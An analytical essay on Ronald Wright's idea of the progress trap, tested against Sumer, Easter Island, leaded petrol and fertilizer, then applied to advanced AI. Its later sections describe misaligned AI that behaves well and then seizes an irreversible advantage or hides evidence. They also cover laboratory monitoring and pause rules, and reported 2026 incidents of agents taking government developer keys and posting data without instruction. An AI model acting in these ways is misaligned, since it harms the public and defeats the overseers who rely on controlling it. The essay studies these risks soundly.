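# Ronald Wright's "progress trap" and its use in thinking about AI risk

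## What did Ronald Wright mean by a progress trap, and does his history support it?

A progress trap is a chain of successes that leads to disaster once it reaches a certain scale, usually after retreat has become costly. The Canadian writer Ronald Wright made the phrase widely known in *A Short History of Progress*, his Massey Lectures of 2004. CBC Radio, House of Anansi Press and Massey College in Toronto sponsor these lectures each year. Wright, who read archaeology and anthropology at Cambridge and also writes novels, gave the five talks in five Canadian cities that November. The book version stayed on Canadian best-seller lists for more than a year and led to a documentary film, *Surviving Progress*, in 2011. Its subject is the fall of ancient societies and what their fall implies for the present one, and other writers have since applied the idea to artificial intelligence. (Ronald Wright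 is not Robert Wright, who published a book on AI, *The God Test*, in 2026.)

Wright gives his fullest short definition of a progress trap in *Can We Still Dodge the Progress Trap?* (2019), a new introduction to his lectures: "a chain of successes which, upon reaching a certain scale, leads to disaster". He adds that people seldom see the danger in time. By this definition, a technique has to work at first to become a trap. Bronwyn Drainie repeats Wright's stock example in Quill and Quire's review of *A Short History of Progress* (2004). Hunters who learned to kill two mammoths instead of one had made progress, but those who learned to drive 200 over a cliff ate well for a while and then starved.

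The term "progress trap" is older than Wright's use of it, though some accounts credit him with coining it. In May 1975 a newspaper in Florence, Alabama, ran an Associated Press story headlined "Brazil Caught in Jaws of Progress Trap", about a government's dilemma over economic growth and ecological damage. *Der Spiegel* applied the German equivalent, *Fortschrittsfalle*, to medicine in 1989. Daniel O'Leary independently studied the behaviour behind such traps in 1990 and later published a book on escaping them.

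### How the trap closes

Wright's cases show how a progress trap forms, which the definition doesn't explain. A technique works, so other people copy it. Food becomes more plentiful, and the population grows until it needs all of the new supply. Towns, temples, armies and tax systems then grow on the surplus. By this stage the society is in lock-in, meaning that it depends on the practice so heavily that giving it up would do serious harm. Wright compared this to climbing a ladder and kicking out the lower rungs. "There is no going back without catastrophe", he wrote, in a passage that *Humanity: Caught in a Progress Trap, Again* (Evans, 2013) quotes at length.

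The damage appears late, in some cases because the physical process is slow, as with erosion. Some of it goes unnoticed because it falls on people who had no say, such as farmers downstream or generations not yet born. Economists call this an externality, a harm or benefit to people or things outside the decision to undertake an activity. When the harm does become obvious, those with the power to change course may be the last to feel it. In Quill and Quire, Drainie reports Wright's view that elites go on prospering long after the land and the common people have begun to suffer. Evans adds that the rich depend on the existing arrangement and have the means to defend it. Some societies respond by doing more of what is hurting them. Ray Grigg, in Common Sense Canadian's *History's Repeating Patterns* (2013), gives the example of the Sumerians, who irrigated more intensively as their soil deteriorated.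 Eventually, turning back would require greater sacrifices than anyone is prepared to make.

Lock-in carries most of the weight here. Without it a harmful practice is only a mistake, and people who notice a mistake can stop.

Wright himself asked why, if civilizations destroy themselves so regularly, more people are alive than ever. As Evans summarises it, he answered that early collapses were local. Large parts of the world were still thinly settled, so people could move. Damaged land recovered if left alone long enough, and trade could make up a shortage in one region with grain from another. Wright put the world's population at the height of the Roman Empire at about 200 million, compared with nearly eight billion in 2019. Europe later gained two more continents to draw on. No comparable reserve remains, and a single civilization now draws on the whole planet, so he expected the next collapse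 to be global.

Wright bases this last step on present conditions. The ancient cases, including Sumer, cannot confirm it because none of them involved a worldwide economy. Trade lets a country with a failed harvest buy food elsewhere, which most Sumerian towns could do only within narrow limits, but it also spreads shocks between countries. Wright gave more weight to the second effect, and he may be right.

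### Salt in Sumer

Southern Iraq is Wright's best case, and the one for which we have figures. The Sumerians farmed a hot, flat plain with very little rain and watered their fields from the rivers. River water contains some dissolved salt, which stays behind when the water evaporates from a badly drained field. Heavy irrigation also raises the water table, and salty groundwater then creeps up through the soil and leaves more salt around the roots. Rain or extra irrigation can wash the salt back down, which is called leaching, if the water can drain away.

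In *Science* in 1958, Thorkild Jacobsen and Robert Adams argued that salt had built up over centuries and helped to move power north, towards Babylon. Mark Altaweel, an archaeologist at University College London, reviews their evidence and later additions to it in *Simulating the Effects of Salinization on Irrigation Agriculture in Southern Mesopotamia*. He reports that, in ancient texts, yields around Lagash fell from 2,537 litres of grain per hectare in about 2400 BC to 1,460 litres in about 2100 BC. At Larsa, in another part of the plain, the average in about 1700 BC was roughly 897 litres. Barley, which tolerates salt, also rose from 80% of the crop in about 2350 BC to 97.8% three centuries later, while emmer (an old form of wheat) fell from 15% to 1.7% and other wheat from 0.6% to 0.2%.

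Wright described a faster and more complete failure than the Lagash records show. In the passage that Evans quotes, he says that by 2000 BC scribes were reporting that the earth had turned white, every crop was failing, and yields had dropped to a third of their original level. Comparing Larsa in 1700 BC with Lagash in 2400 BC gives a drop to about a third, but those are two different places seven centuries apart. At Lagash itself, the recorded fall was about 42% over three centuries, which is a grave loss for a state that lives on grain.

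Other scholars doubt that salt had even this much effect. Powell (1985), in *Salt, Seed, and Yields in Sumerian Agriculture*, attacked the whole theory. According to Altaweel, he argued that farmers could rest their fields and flush the soil with extra water, and so might have kept salt from becoming a serious problem. Artzy and Hillel (1988), in *A defense of the theory of progressive soil salinization*, replied that farmers in those conditions could do practically nothing to control salinization. There is also no agreed figure for a normal yield on this plain, so nobody can say how far the later harvests fell short of one.

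Altaweel tried to settle the point with a computer model of 266 blocks of fields around the cities of Nippur and Uruk at about 2100–2000 BC. Each run lasts 200 simulated years, and yields are scaled from 0 to 1, where 1 means no salt damage. In the baseline runs, farmers plant each field every other year, and the low-lying basin fields, which drain worst, stop producing altogether within about 40 years. A second set of runs adds an externality by letting the salt and rising groundwater spread from the basins to better fields upslope, so farmers there lose their crops because of conditions on other people's land.

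In the third set of runs, which bears most directly on Powell's argument, farmers rest a field for longer once its yield has dropped by a fifth. On the best-drained land near Nippur, the average yield rises from 0.66 to 0.82, and most fields need little more than the usual one year of rest. Basin fields near Nippur recover to 0.58 at best, and those near Uruk only to 0.30. So Powell had a point, since much of the plain could have stayed productive with sensible management. Longer rest fails when the irrigation water itself turns salty. At the highest salinity Altaweel tried, a level found in parts of Iraq today, the best-drained fields yield 0.30 near Nippur and 0.22 near Uruk, and some fields need more than 25 years of rest. A drier climate could have made the rivers that salty. Altaweel suspects it did in the early second millennium BC, when the number of settlements fell, but says direct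 environmental evidence is still missing.

This evidence doesn't refute Wright's case, and in one respect it strengthens it. Resting fields for longer controls the salt, but a town can do this only if it can feed itself from the fields still planted. The usual rotation already leaves half the land idle in any year, and a second year of rest raises that to two-thirds. A small population with spare land can manage this, but a large one cannot, and the Sumerian population was large because irrigation had worked so well. On this reading, the farmers may have known exactly what was wrong and how to fix it, but been unable to leave enough land unplanted. That is closer to lock-in than Wright's picture of people who failed to see the danger. It also leaves room for bad luck with the weather, which his version mostly omits.

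It is harder to say how long the trap took to close. People had farmed the plain for thousands of years before recorded yields began to fall, but *Morphodynamic Foundations of Sumer*, a study of how the region's cities arose, notes that it is still uncertain when large-scale irrigation became widespread.

### Easter Island

Easter Island is the most famous of Wright's examples and has held up the worst. In his telling, the islanders cut down their forest, partly to build boats and move the great stone statues that honoured their ancestors. The soil washed away, they could no longer build boats for deep-sea fishing, and they fought over the last of the wood. The story was standard by the time Chesworth (2005) reviewed Wright's book together with Jared Diamond's *Collapse*. His review, *Collapse: A Short History of Progress*, calls the story the favourite cautionary example of several scholars.

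The archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo have disputed most of this account. In a 2006 article in *Science*, they dated the first settlement to about AD 1200, centuries later than many earlier estimates, which leaves much less time for a long rise and slow decline. They attribute much of the forest's loss to rats that came with the settlers and ate the palm seeds. They argue that the population fell only after European ships arrived, bringing disease and later slave raids. Wright did know about the rats, and near the end of the book he imagined the islanders gathering the last seeds and planting them out of the rats' reach.

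Genetic evidence now supports Hunt and Lipo on the population. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues (2024), in *Nature*, sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains they dated to between 1670 and 1950. A population crash reduces genetic variety in later generations, even if numbers recover. The team estimated the island's past population size from the genomes, simulated a range of histories, and rejected a severe crash in the 1600s, when the older story puts the collapse. Fifteen people is a small sample, and the method could miss a modest decline or a few decades of hunger, but it should have detected the kind of catastrophe Wright described.

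The islanders helped destroy their forest, but the evidence no longer supports the claim that losing it ruined their society. They seem to have carried on farming for generations after the trees were gone.

### The societies that did not fall

Wright counted Stone Age hunting as the first progress trap, but the evidence for it has a similar gap. Large animals vanished from Australia and the Americas after people arrived, though researchers still argue over how much hunting and a changing climate each contributed. The starvation that should have followed is mostly inferred. Evans notes that spear points shrank as hunters turned from mammoths to rabbits, which looks more like a poorer diet than a collapse. Farming then fed far more people than hunting ever had. Wright treated farming as the next trap, which may be right, but his theory is hard to refute if it can count each escape as a new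 trap.

Rome and the Maya are harder to judge. Wright argued that both wore out the land at their centres. For Rome, he pointed to the silt that covers ancient Antioch and the sand around the Libyan city of Leptis Magna. Evans, who admires the book, finds this plausible but leaves the judgment to specialists. Wright also drew on the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's argument that growing complexity brings diminishing returns, which is a different cause of decline from exhausted soil.

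A larger problem is how Wright chose his cases. His argument rests on four societies, all chosen because he believed they had failed. Anyone who studies only failures will find features they share, such as growth, heavy use of their land, and large buildings put up by their rulers. Successful societies had those features too. To find out whether a pattern leads to collapse, one has to look at every society that showed it and count how many fell. Wright did not do this, so his book cannot be used to estimate how likely a progress trap is to end in collapse.

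Wright discussed two civilizations that lasted, Egypt and China. Barkley (2013), in *A Short History of Progress*, gives Wright's explanation that each had an unusual natural advantage. The Nile brought fresh soil from the south every year, and China had so much topsoil that farmers could lose a great deal of it and keep farming. Wright also gave their farmers some credit for working with natural cycles. These explanations are sensible, but they weaken the theory to the claim that intensive farming ruins a society unless the land can withstand it, and the only evidence that the land can withstand it is that the society still exists.

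Iceland is a better test because its natural resources were poor. The Norse settlers cut down nearly all the trees, their sheep ate the seedlings, and the wind carried topsoil into the sea. Icelandic society has nonetheless lasted for more than a thousand years. Chesworth, drawing on Diamond, attributes this to a strong sense of community, a religion that made few material demands, and above all contact with Europe, which could send help. The Norse colony in Greenland lost that contact and died out. Both cases fit Wright's point about exits fairly well, but they fit his general pattern less well because Iceland suffered much of the damage without collapsing.

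Progress traps are a real hazard, but we don't know how common they are. A technique can do good at a small scale and harm at a large one, the harm can come generations after the benefit, and the growth that the benefit makes possible can make it very hard to stop. The Sumerian evidence supports all of this, even if salt was only one of several causes. There is much less evidence that rulers block reform. Evans reports denial, concentrated wealth and grandiose building in Sumer's last years, but kings also built grandly in good centuries. The claim that such societies usually collapse, often soon after their peak, is not supported, because Easter Island is no longer a sound example and there is no proper count of cases.

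### Weapons and the rebellion of the tools

One of Wright's examples concerns weapons rather than soil or game. In the opening chapter of *A Short History of Progress* (2004), he traces explosives from the Chinese firecracker to the cannon, the high-explosive shell and the atomic bomb. Each step was an improvement by the standards of the people who made it, but with the atomic bomb, he wrote, "we have made rather too much progress".

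The case of the atomic bomb differs from Sumer in almost every way. No resource ran out, and the disaster has not happened, so the bomb shows that a series of improvements can lead to mortal danger, but not that the disaster will follow. Its makers also saw the danger early. Wright records that several of them told politicians in the 1940s that the new weapons had to be destroyed. The weapons remain because each state that has them is afraid to give them up while others keep theirs. This is a form of lock-in, but it comes from rivalry rather than from the need to feed a population.

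The last chapter, "The Rebellion of the Tools", takes its title from a Maya story in which pots, pans and grindstones come to life and take revenge on their owners. According to reviews by Evans and the Australian barrister Keim, the chapter's main themes are population growth, inequality and the strain that both put on the land. Although the title sounds like a warning about machines, neither reviewer mentions anything in the chapter about computers, biotechnology or nanotechnology.

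Nine years later, Wright (2013) did name these technologies, saying in the interview *Which Will Win, Wisdom or Greed?* that bio-engineering, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence would inevitably bring "new Progress Traps that we cannot foresee". He did not argue for this claim or say how such a trap would work. His own history gives little support to "inevitably", since Egypt and China lasted for millennia. The atomic bomb also fits poorly with "cannot foresee", because the people who built it saw the danger at once but could not get anyone to act on it.

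## How have metacrisis writers and AI commentators used the idea?

Wright predicted in 2013 that AI would bring new progress traps, but he didn't explain how. Writers on the "metacrisis" have since offered an explanation, although they use other names for the idea and seem to have reached it independently. The term "metacrisis" refers to ecological, military and technological dangers that, they argue, share underlying causes and so can't be solved one at a time. The best-known of these writers, Daniel Schmachtenberger, argues that AI makes almost every other danger worse.

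### Why rivals find it hard to stop

*Metacrisis*, an online overview of the concept, lists some causes that Schmachtenberger thinks these dangers share. One is perverse incentives, as when a company profits by leaving its waste for others to clean up. Another is multipolar traps, competitions in which each party acts sensibly for itself but all end up worse off, as in an arms race.

Schmachtenberger explained how such a trap works in a 2023 interview on The Great Simplification, Nate Hagens's podcast about energy and the economy. In his thought experiment, some early farmers refuse to yoke and whip an ox because they believe the animal has a spirit. Their neighbours plough with oxen, grow more food and survive bad years better, and their numbers grow until they can overwhelm the people who refused. He calls technologies like the plough "obligate" because any group that rejects them loses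 to groups that adopt them.

Among Wright's main cases only the atomic bomb clearly involved this kind of lock-in, but Schmachtenberger puts rivalry at the centre of his account.

He argues that the way out is a rule that binds everyone, such as the Sabbath. People who work seven days a week get ahead of those who rest, until everyone has to work seven days and nobody is better off. A law that makes everyone rest, with a severe punishment for breaking it, removes the advantage. He applies the same reasoning to pollution. A company that paid the full environmental cost of its materials would have to charge far more than its competitors, so no company can pay it unless they all do.

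Rules need enforcement, which brings its own danger. Schmachtenberger describes two bad outcomes. Rivalry could continue with increasingly powerful technology until it causes a catastrophe, or a government or company could gain enough power to prevent the catastrophe and use that power to oppress people. Avoiding one outcome can make the other more likely, because surveillance good enough to find every secret weapons laboratory would also find every dissident. Schmachtenberger uses the term "third attractor" for a future that avoids both. In *AI & the Metacrisis*, Fernando (2023) gives AI an essential role in both the danger and the way out.

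### Leaded petrol and fertilizer

The Consilience Project's *Development in Progress* (2024) applies this thinking to technology in general. Schmachtenberger is a founder of the Project, which publishes long essays on technology and society. The essay's central claim is that most of today's worst problems, including climate change, species extinction and the threat of nuclear war, are unintended results of attempts to solve earlier problems. It attributes them to "immature progress" (also "naive" or "fake" progress), in which people judge advances by narrow gains and don't count the side effects.

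The essay opens with leaded petrol. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking, a fault that reduced their performance and damaged them. The exhaust released lead, which harms the brain, especially in children. In 1979 alone, American cars put more than 200 million pounds of it (about 90,000 tonnes) into the air. The last country to allow leaded petrol in ordinary cars banned it only in 2021.

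Some of the figures for the damage should be read with caution. The Consilience Project says that leaded petrol lowered humanity's combined IQ by nearly a billion points, while Schmachtenberger, in a 2024 interview on The Great Simplification, gave a figure of a billion for the United States alone. His version is probably closer to the original research, since the notes to the Project's essay cite a study of the American population. The Project also reports that lead caused 5.5 million deaths from heart disease in 2019. That estimate covers lead from every source, in a year when hardly any country still sold leaded petrol for cars, so it can't measure the harm done by Midgley's invention.

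Leaded petrol did enormous harm, but it is a weak example of a progress trap. Refiners could make petrol without lead, and people kept driving after the bans. The bans came late more because of weak regulation and commercial interests than because of lock-in.

Fertilizer is a much better example. Crops need nitrogen, but most plants can't use the nitrogen that fills the air. Farmers used to supply it with manure, guano and crops that enrich the soil. In 1909 Fritz Haber found a way to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia, and by 1913 Carl Bosch had made the process work on an industrial scale. Synthetic fertilizer made from this ammonia raised harvests so much that the Consilience Project estimates almost two-fifths of the people now alive would not exist without it. Nearly half the nitrogen in human bodies came from this process.

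The harms appeared more slowly. Fertilizer washes off fields into rivers and the sea, where it feeds algae that use up the oxygen and leave "dead zones" for marine life. Nitrates get into drinking water. Making and using nitrogen fertilizer produces about 2% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and manufacturing it relies on natural gas, which is finite. Meanwhile, world population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 6 billion in 2000.

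This closely resembles Sumer. Giving up synthetic fertilizer quickly would now cause mass starvation, so the world is locked into using it. Unlike Sumer's, world harvests have not collapsed, so the fertilizer case shows how dependence forms but not that disaster follows. The Project prefers regenerative agriculture, which uses compost, varied crops and careful grazing to rebuild the soil, but does not estimate how many people this could feed.

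The essay weakens its case by blaming fertilizer for too much. Its list of more than 30 harms includes bad teeth from simple grains, which people ate for thousands of years before Haber, and plastic particles from greenhouses and irrigation pipes. The Project admits that some of these links are looser than others. Critics say that farming without synthetic fertilizer would take far more land, and the Project replies that they assume the population would be just as large. The reply is correct, but the alternative is a world with billions fewer people, and the Project never explains how to weigh their lives against the damage.

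The Consilience Project's treatment of poverty has a similar problem. It accuses believers in progress of picking convenient statistics, then points out that about as many people live in extreme poverty today as in 1800. According to a source in its own notes, the world had 0.9 billion people in 1800, and almost all of them were extremely poor. More than eight billion people are alive now, so the share in extreme poverty has fallen from nearly everyone to about a tenth.

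The claim that successful solutions cause most of our worst problems has the same weakness as Wright's choice of fallen civilizations. Anyone who works backwards from today's worst problems will find an invention behind many of them, but won't learn how often inventions turn out badly. The Project accepts that anaesthetics and the end of smallpox were real gains. Nearly every technology surely has some bad side effects, but that is a much weaker claim than that most technologies do more harm than good.

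### What the Consilience Project would do

The Consilience Project's first remedy is to ask whether a problem needs a new invention. Schmachtenberger made the same point in another interview on The Great Simplification (2024), saying that removing something is often the best solution but markets reward people for making something new.

If a new product does seem necessary, the Project recommends that its designers try "yellow teaming". The name comes from red teaming, in which people attack a plan or product to find out how it could fail. A yellow team looks for harms the product may cause elsewhere even if it works perfectly. It asks what the product will take from the natural world, who will gain power from it, what habits it will displace and how competitors will respond. The Project thinks this could have changed Twitter, whose designers wanted a place for short public posts and produced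 something that also suits propagandists with many fake accounts.

The Project wants regulators to make developers of the most dangerous technologies, including AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, prove that their products are safe. Developers would have to complete a rigorous safety analysis before getting legal approval, much as aircraft makers do, instead of selling a product until somebody proves it harmful.

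These proposals are sensible, but yellow teaming requires foresight that people often lack. The essay's notes mention the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. People can't easily predict a technology's effects until it is in wide use, and by then it is hard to change. A yellow team in 1913 might have foreseen that more food would mean more people, but it is less likely to have foreseen dead zones at sea. A strict burden of proof might have kept lead out of petrol, but it might also have delayed the fertilizer that billions of people came to depend on.

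The other difficulty is competition. As the Project acknowledges, companies that spend money preventing side effects lose ground to companies that don't. Voluntary yellow teaming therefore can't end a race, and any rule has to cover all the competitors. But the Project also believes that businesses have captured much of the American government through lobbying and campaign donations. It calls for limits on both, which those businesses would have good reason to oppose.

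### Did any of this come from Wright?

*Development in Progress* doesn't mention Wright or use the phrase "progress trap", and none of its 357 notes cites him. The Consilience Project does cite Joseph Tainter, on whom Wright also drew, as well as Jared Diamond's *Collapse* and *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report on population and resources. Some of the resemblance to Wright's argument may come from this shared background.

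In the 2023 interview on The Great Simplification, Schmachtenberger mentioned early hunters who wiped out their prey and farmers who ruined their topsoil. He said environmental damage had been ending civilizations for thousands of years, but only industrial technology made it possible to wreck the whole biosphere. Wright had made almost the same argument in 2004. The two differ mainly over why people don't stop. Wright stressed short-sightedness and rulers who protect their privileges, while Schmachtenberger puts more weight on competitors who may see the danger but would lose ground by stopping first.

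### Why AI would make everything else worse

Schmachtenberger bases his argument about AI on a distinction between intelligence, the ability to achieve goals, and wisdom, the ability to choose goals with regard to everything they affect. He thinks people have done most of their damage by pursuing narrow goals very effectively. In his view, AI makes people more effective without improving their goals, so it adds to the harm they already do.

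He used oil as one of his examples in the 2024 interview on The Great Simplification. AI can help the climate by finding leaks in gas pipelines, but it can also analyze seismic records to locate oil and make it cheaper to extract. He said that 92% of oil companies had major contracts with AI companies, without naming a source. He also pointed to military targeting, battle planning and police surveillance, which connect AI to the second of his bad outcomes as well as the first.

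Greater efficiency may save less energy than people hope. When a machine uses less energy, running it costs less, so people use it more and find new uses for it. This is the Jevons paradox, named after the 19th-century economist who noticed it with steam engines. In the 2023 interview, Hagens said that energy efficiency had improved by 36% since 1990 while energy use had risen by 63%. Those figures fit the paradox but don't prove it, since population and incomes also grew, and energy use might have risen faster without the improvement.

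Schmachtenberger also worries about how quickly people come to depend on AI. He said GPT-3 had gained 100 million users in about six weeks, though he presumably meant ChatGPT, which took about two months. Other companies then released similar systems or built businesses on them, which made the technology much harder to withdraw. This part of his argument is the closest to Wright's, though the lock-in he describes forms within months instead of centuries.

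He attributes the speed to a multipolar trap. By his 2024 account, OpenAI was founded to protect the world from the dangers of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Some of its staff then left to found Anthropic because they feared OpenAI was moving too fast, but they decided that they had to build advanced models to test them, which took a great deal of money. Each attempt to make AI safer thus added another competitor. He said the leaders of such companies tell themselves that nobody can stop artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking) and that they had better get there first.

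He called this the most extreme case of motivated reasoning he had ever seen. Perhaps it is, but his own story about the plough leads to much the same conclusion, since the group that holds back loses. The disagreement is over whether the competitors could reach a binding agreement. In its notes, the Consilience Project argues that only those with a chance of winning an arms race can stop it, and that they have a motive to call an agreement impossible.

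Based on his view of lead, Schmachtenberger argues that where such technology carries a "non trivial possibility" of irreversible catastrophe, developers should have to prove it is safe before releasing it. The Project adds that regulators should consider how well anyone understands the system and how it might combine with other technologies. It doesn't specify how small a risk must be to count as trivial, and the rule's effect on AI would depend almost entirely on that threshold.

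### Who calls AI a progress trap?

Hardly any prominent metacrisis writers or AI commentators use the idea by name. The clearest use of the phrase is still Wright's own, in his 2013 interview. *Redefining Progress*, a podcast episode about the Consilience essay, comes close in meaning. The episode's introduction connects "fake progress" with companies that race to develop AI and underinvest in safety because of competition. But "fake progress" is the Consilience Project's term, and there seems to be no established body of work that treats AI as a progress trap in Wright's sense.

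### Objections to the metacrisis

The metacrisis has had a cool reception among effective altruists, many of whom work on AI safety. A post on their forum, *Why are we not talking more about the metacrisis perspective*, asked why they so rarely engaged with Schmachtenberger's work. One commenter said they knew little about it, found the concept suspicious, and thought people would read a well-written evaluation. This sounds more like unfamiliarity than considered rejection, though it is only one reply.

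A more serious objection is that coordination problems are as old as history. Schmachtenberger's own examples, the plough and the Sabbath, go back thousands of years. If rivalry has always existed, it can't by itself explain why civilization should be in unusual danger now. He reasonably answers that technology has become far more powerful. But then the power of the technology explains most of the danger, which leaves less for the theory of shared causes to explain.

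The claim that nobody can solve these problems one at a time is also too strong. *CRI Reality Check* (2026), which assesses strategies for improving the world within the metacrisis framework, covers the environmental movement, the United Nations, and the campaigns for civil rights and women's suffrage. Many such efforts achieved a great deal by concentrating on one problem. Governments took lead out of petrol country by country, while arms races and perverse incentives continued. AI may be harder to deal with in this way, because a country that gave up advanced AI might give its rivals a great advantage, which banning leaded petrol did not.

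## Does advanced AI have the features of a progress trap?

Wright's definition of a progress trap and his cases imply four conditions, though he never lists them. First, the technique has to bring real success early on. Second, its harm has to come to exceed its benefit as its use grows. Third, society has to become locked in to it. Fourth, those with the power to turn back must fail to do so once the harm is plain. Leaded petrol, for example, does not meet the third condition.

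### An invented example

A simple example with invented numbers shows how the conditions work together. Suppose a society uses a technique at scale x, which brings a benefit of 10x a year and a harm of 0.1x². Doubling the scale doubles the benefit but quadruples the harm.

| Scale (x) | Yearly benefit | Yearly harm | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 60 | 600 | 360 | 240 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
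| 120 | 1,200 | 1,440 | −240 |

The best scale is 50. Growing to 60 reduces the society's net benefit by only 10 a year, which few people would notice, and the society is still better off than if it had never used the technique until the scale reaches 100. As in the Collingridge dilemma, turning back would probably be easiest at this stage, but there is little visible reason to do it.

At 120 the society loses 240 a year, and returning to 50 would leave it 490 a year better off. But suppose returning has a one-time cost of 600, in lost jobs and new equipment. A government that counts only the first year sees a net loss of 110 and stays at 120. If it counted two years, it would see a net gain of 380.

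This government bears all the harm itself. If the harm fell on other people instead, as an externality, the users would see a benefit of 10x and no reason to stop growing. The problem is harder with AI because nobody knows the shape of either curve.

### Growing reliance on AI

AI easily meets the first condition. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that people were using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra so heavily in September 2026 that the company stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

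*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed argument for the other three conditions. The paper frames this argument in terms of economics, culture and government, so reading it as a progress trap is an interpretation. The argument has six steps.

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems on course partly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought. Governments need taxpayers, and soldiers can refuse orders.
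3. As AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, such as addictive entertainment, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company that grows rich by replacing its workers can spend the money on changing the law.
6. People end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps eventually unable to feed themselves.

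None of this requires an AI to seize power or disobey anyone. Each system could do exactly what its owner asked.

The second condition, harm that outgrows benefit, is clearest in a simplified model of automation that Kulveit and colleagues include. In it, wages rise at first, then collapse before machines can do every task, so workers would have good reason to welcome AI for years. The model illustrates a possible future, and nobody has shown that real wages will follow it.

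Their case for lock-in is stronger. Companies that insist on close human oversight would lose business to companies that let AI decide, and countries face similar pressure from rivals. People also stop training for work they expect machines to take over, so after a generation there might be nobody left who could take the work back.

Some remedies could make matters worse. If a government taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, citizens would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes or labour. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their people. Norway is one exception, since it has a large oil income and is still a democracy, though it was a democracy before it found oil. Strong institutions might survive the loss of the economic need that helped create them, at least for a while.

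The resulting disaster would differ from Sumer's, where failing harvests eventually hurt the state as well as the farmers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that in the past, even cruel systems tended to collapse if they couldn't meet basic human needs. An economy run by AI might survive without meeting those needs. Output could keep growing while people lost their say in what it was for, so the usual measures of prosperity would not reveal the problem.

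The argument depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption. That assumption looks reasonable at present. The assumption that people would lose their political power along with their jobs is more doubtful, because governments court pensioners, who don't work either, although pensioners live in countries that still depend on other people's work.

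### Doctors who got used to AI

A study of colonoscopy is a small-scale test of whether relying on AI makes it harder for people to work without it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 20 randomised trials, AI raised the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma by 8.1 percentage points.

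Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. After its introduction, the centres used AI on some days but not others. The study included 1,443 patients and 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

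The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be slight or very large. With AI the rate was 25.3%, better than the 22.4% the same doctors managed without it but no better than their rate before AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI, because if AI makes doctors worse at working alone, it will look more useful by comparison.

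The study has serious limits. It was observational and involved few doctors and only one AI product. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been more hurried, and the team had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found hardly changed. An editorial on another study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called that study's results reassuring.

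Even if the drop was real, the Polish centres aren't locked in yet, since they could still switch the AI off. The study didn't test whether the doctors' skills would recover. But it suggests how AI could become harder to give up without anyone deciding that it should. The doctors in the study had an average of more than 27 years' experience to fall back on, which a doctor who trained with AI from the start would not have.

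### Sudden loss of control

Much of the research on AI catastrophe concerns a faster scenario, in which a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend) behaves well for a time and then acts abruptly to gain an advantage that nobody can reverse.

This fits Wright's pattern less well, because the danger may depend more on how capable a system is than on how many people use it. Even a single model in a laboratory could be dangerous. After a cyberattack on the AI start-up Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced new monitoring for models that it was still training or testing. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the monitoring should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they have to pause the work. Models at that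 stage have no customers, so nobody outside the company depends on them.

The harm would also grow differently. In the invented example it grows steadily, so a society that overshoots has time to notice. In a sudden takeover, the harm might stay small until AI reached some unknown level of capability, and then become total. A misaligned AI might also hide the evidence, whereas salt is visible in a field. Many AI models write out their reasoning as they work, but according to Fortune this isn't always an accurate guide to their goals.

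There is also a reasonable case that advanced AI is a progress trap. Wright himself counted explosives as one, and they grew in power from the firecracker to the atomic bomb. Each AI model is likewise a success that helps pay for a stronger one. Wide use adds to the danger, since a misaligned system running in thousands of companies has more accounts and machines to work through and is harder to switch off. The lesser incidents of 2026 also suggest that there may be some warning before a catastrophe, unlike in the pure version of the scenario.

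The first reading is more convincing. If "scale" can mean either power or extent of use, nearly any dangerous invention counts as a progress trap, and lock-in no longer helps much to distinguish one from another. Gradual loss of control is a much closer match. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes it as smaller disruptions, involving many AI systems, that accumulate and weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe.

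### Two retreats in 2026

The fourth condition concerns whether people turn back, and there is now some evidence on this. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, its second halt in three months. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that news of the pause came just after the company disclosed several incidents on federal websites. In one, its agents found developer keys for government data at the Department of Education. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to.

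Days later OpenAI also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

So a leading company did stop, at some disadvantage to itself, which counts against the idea that competition makes stopping impossible. But Condon reported that OpenAI planned to resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI also held back only future models and left existing ones in use. In terms of the invented example, it stayed at 120 for a time and did not go back to 50.

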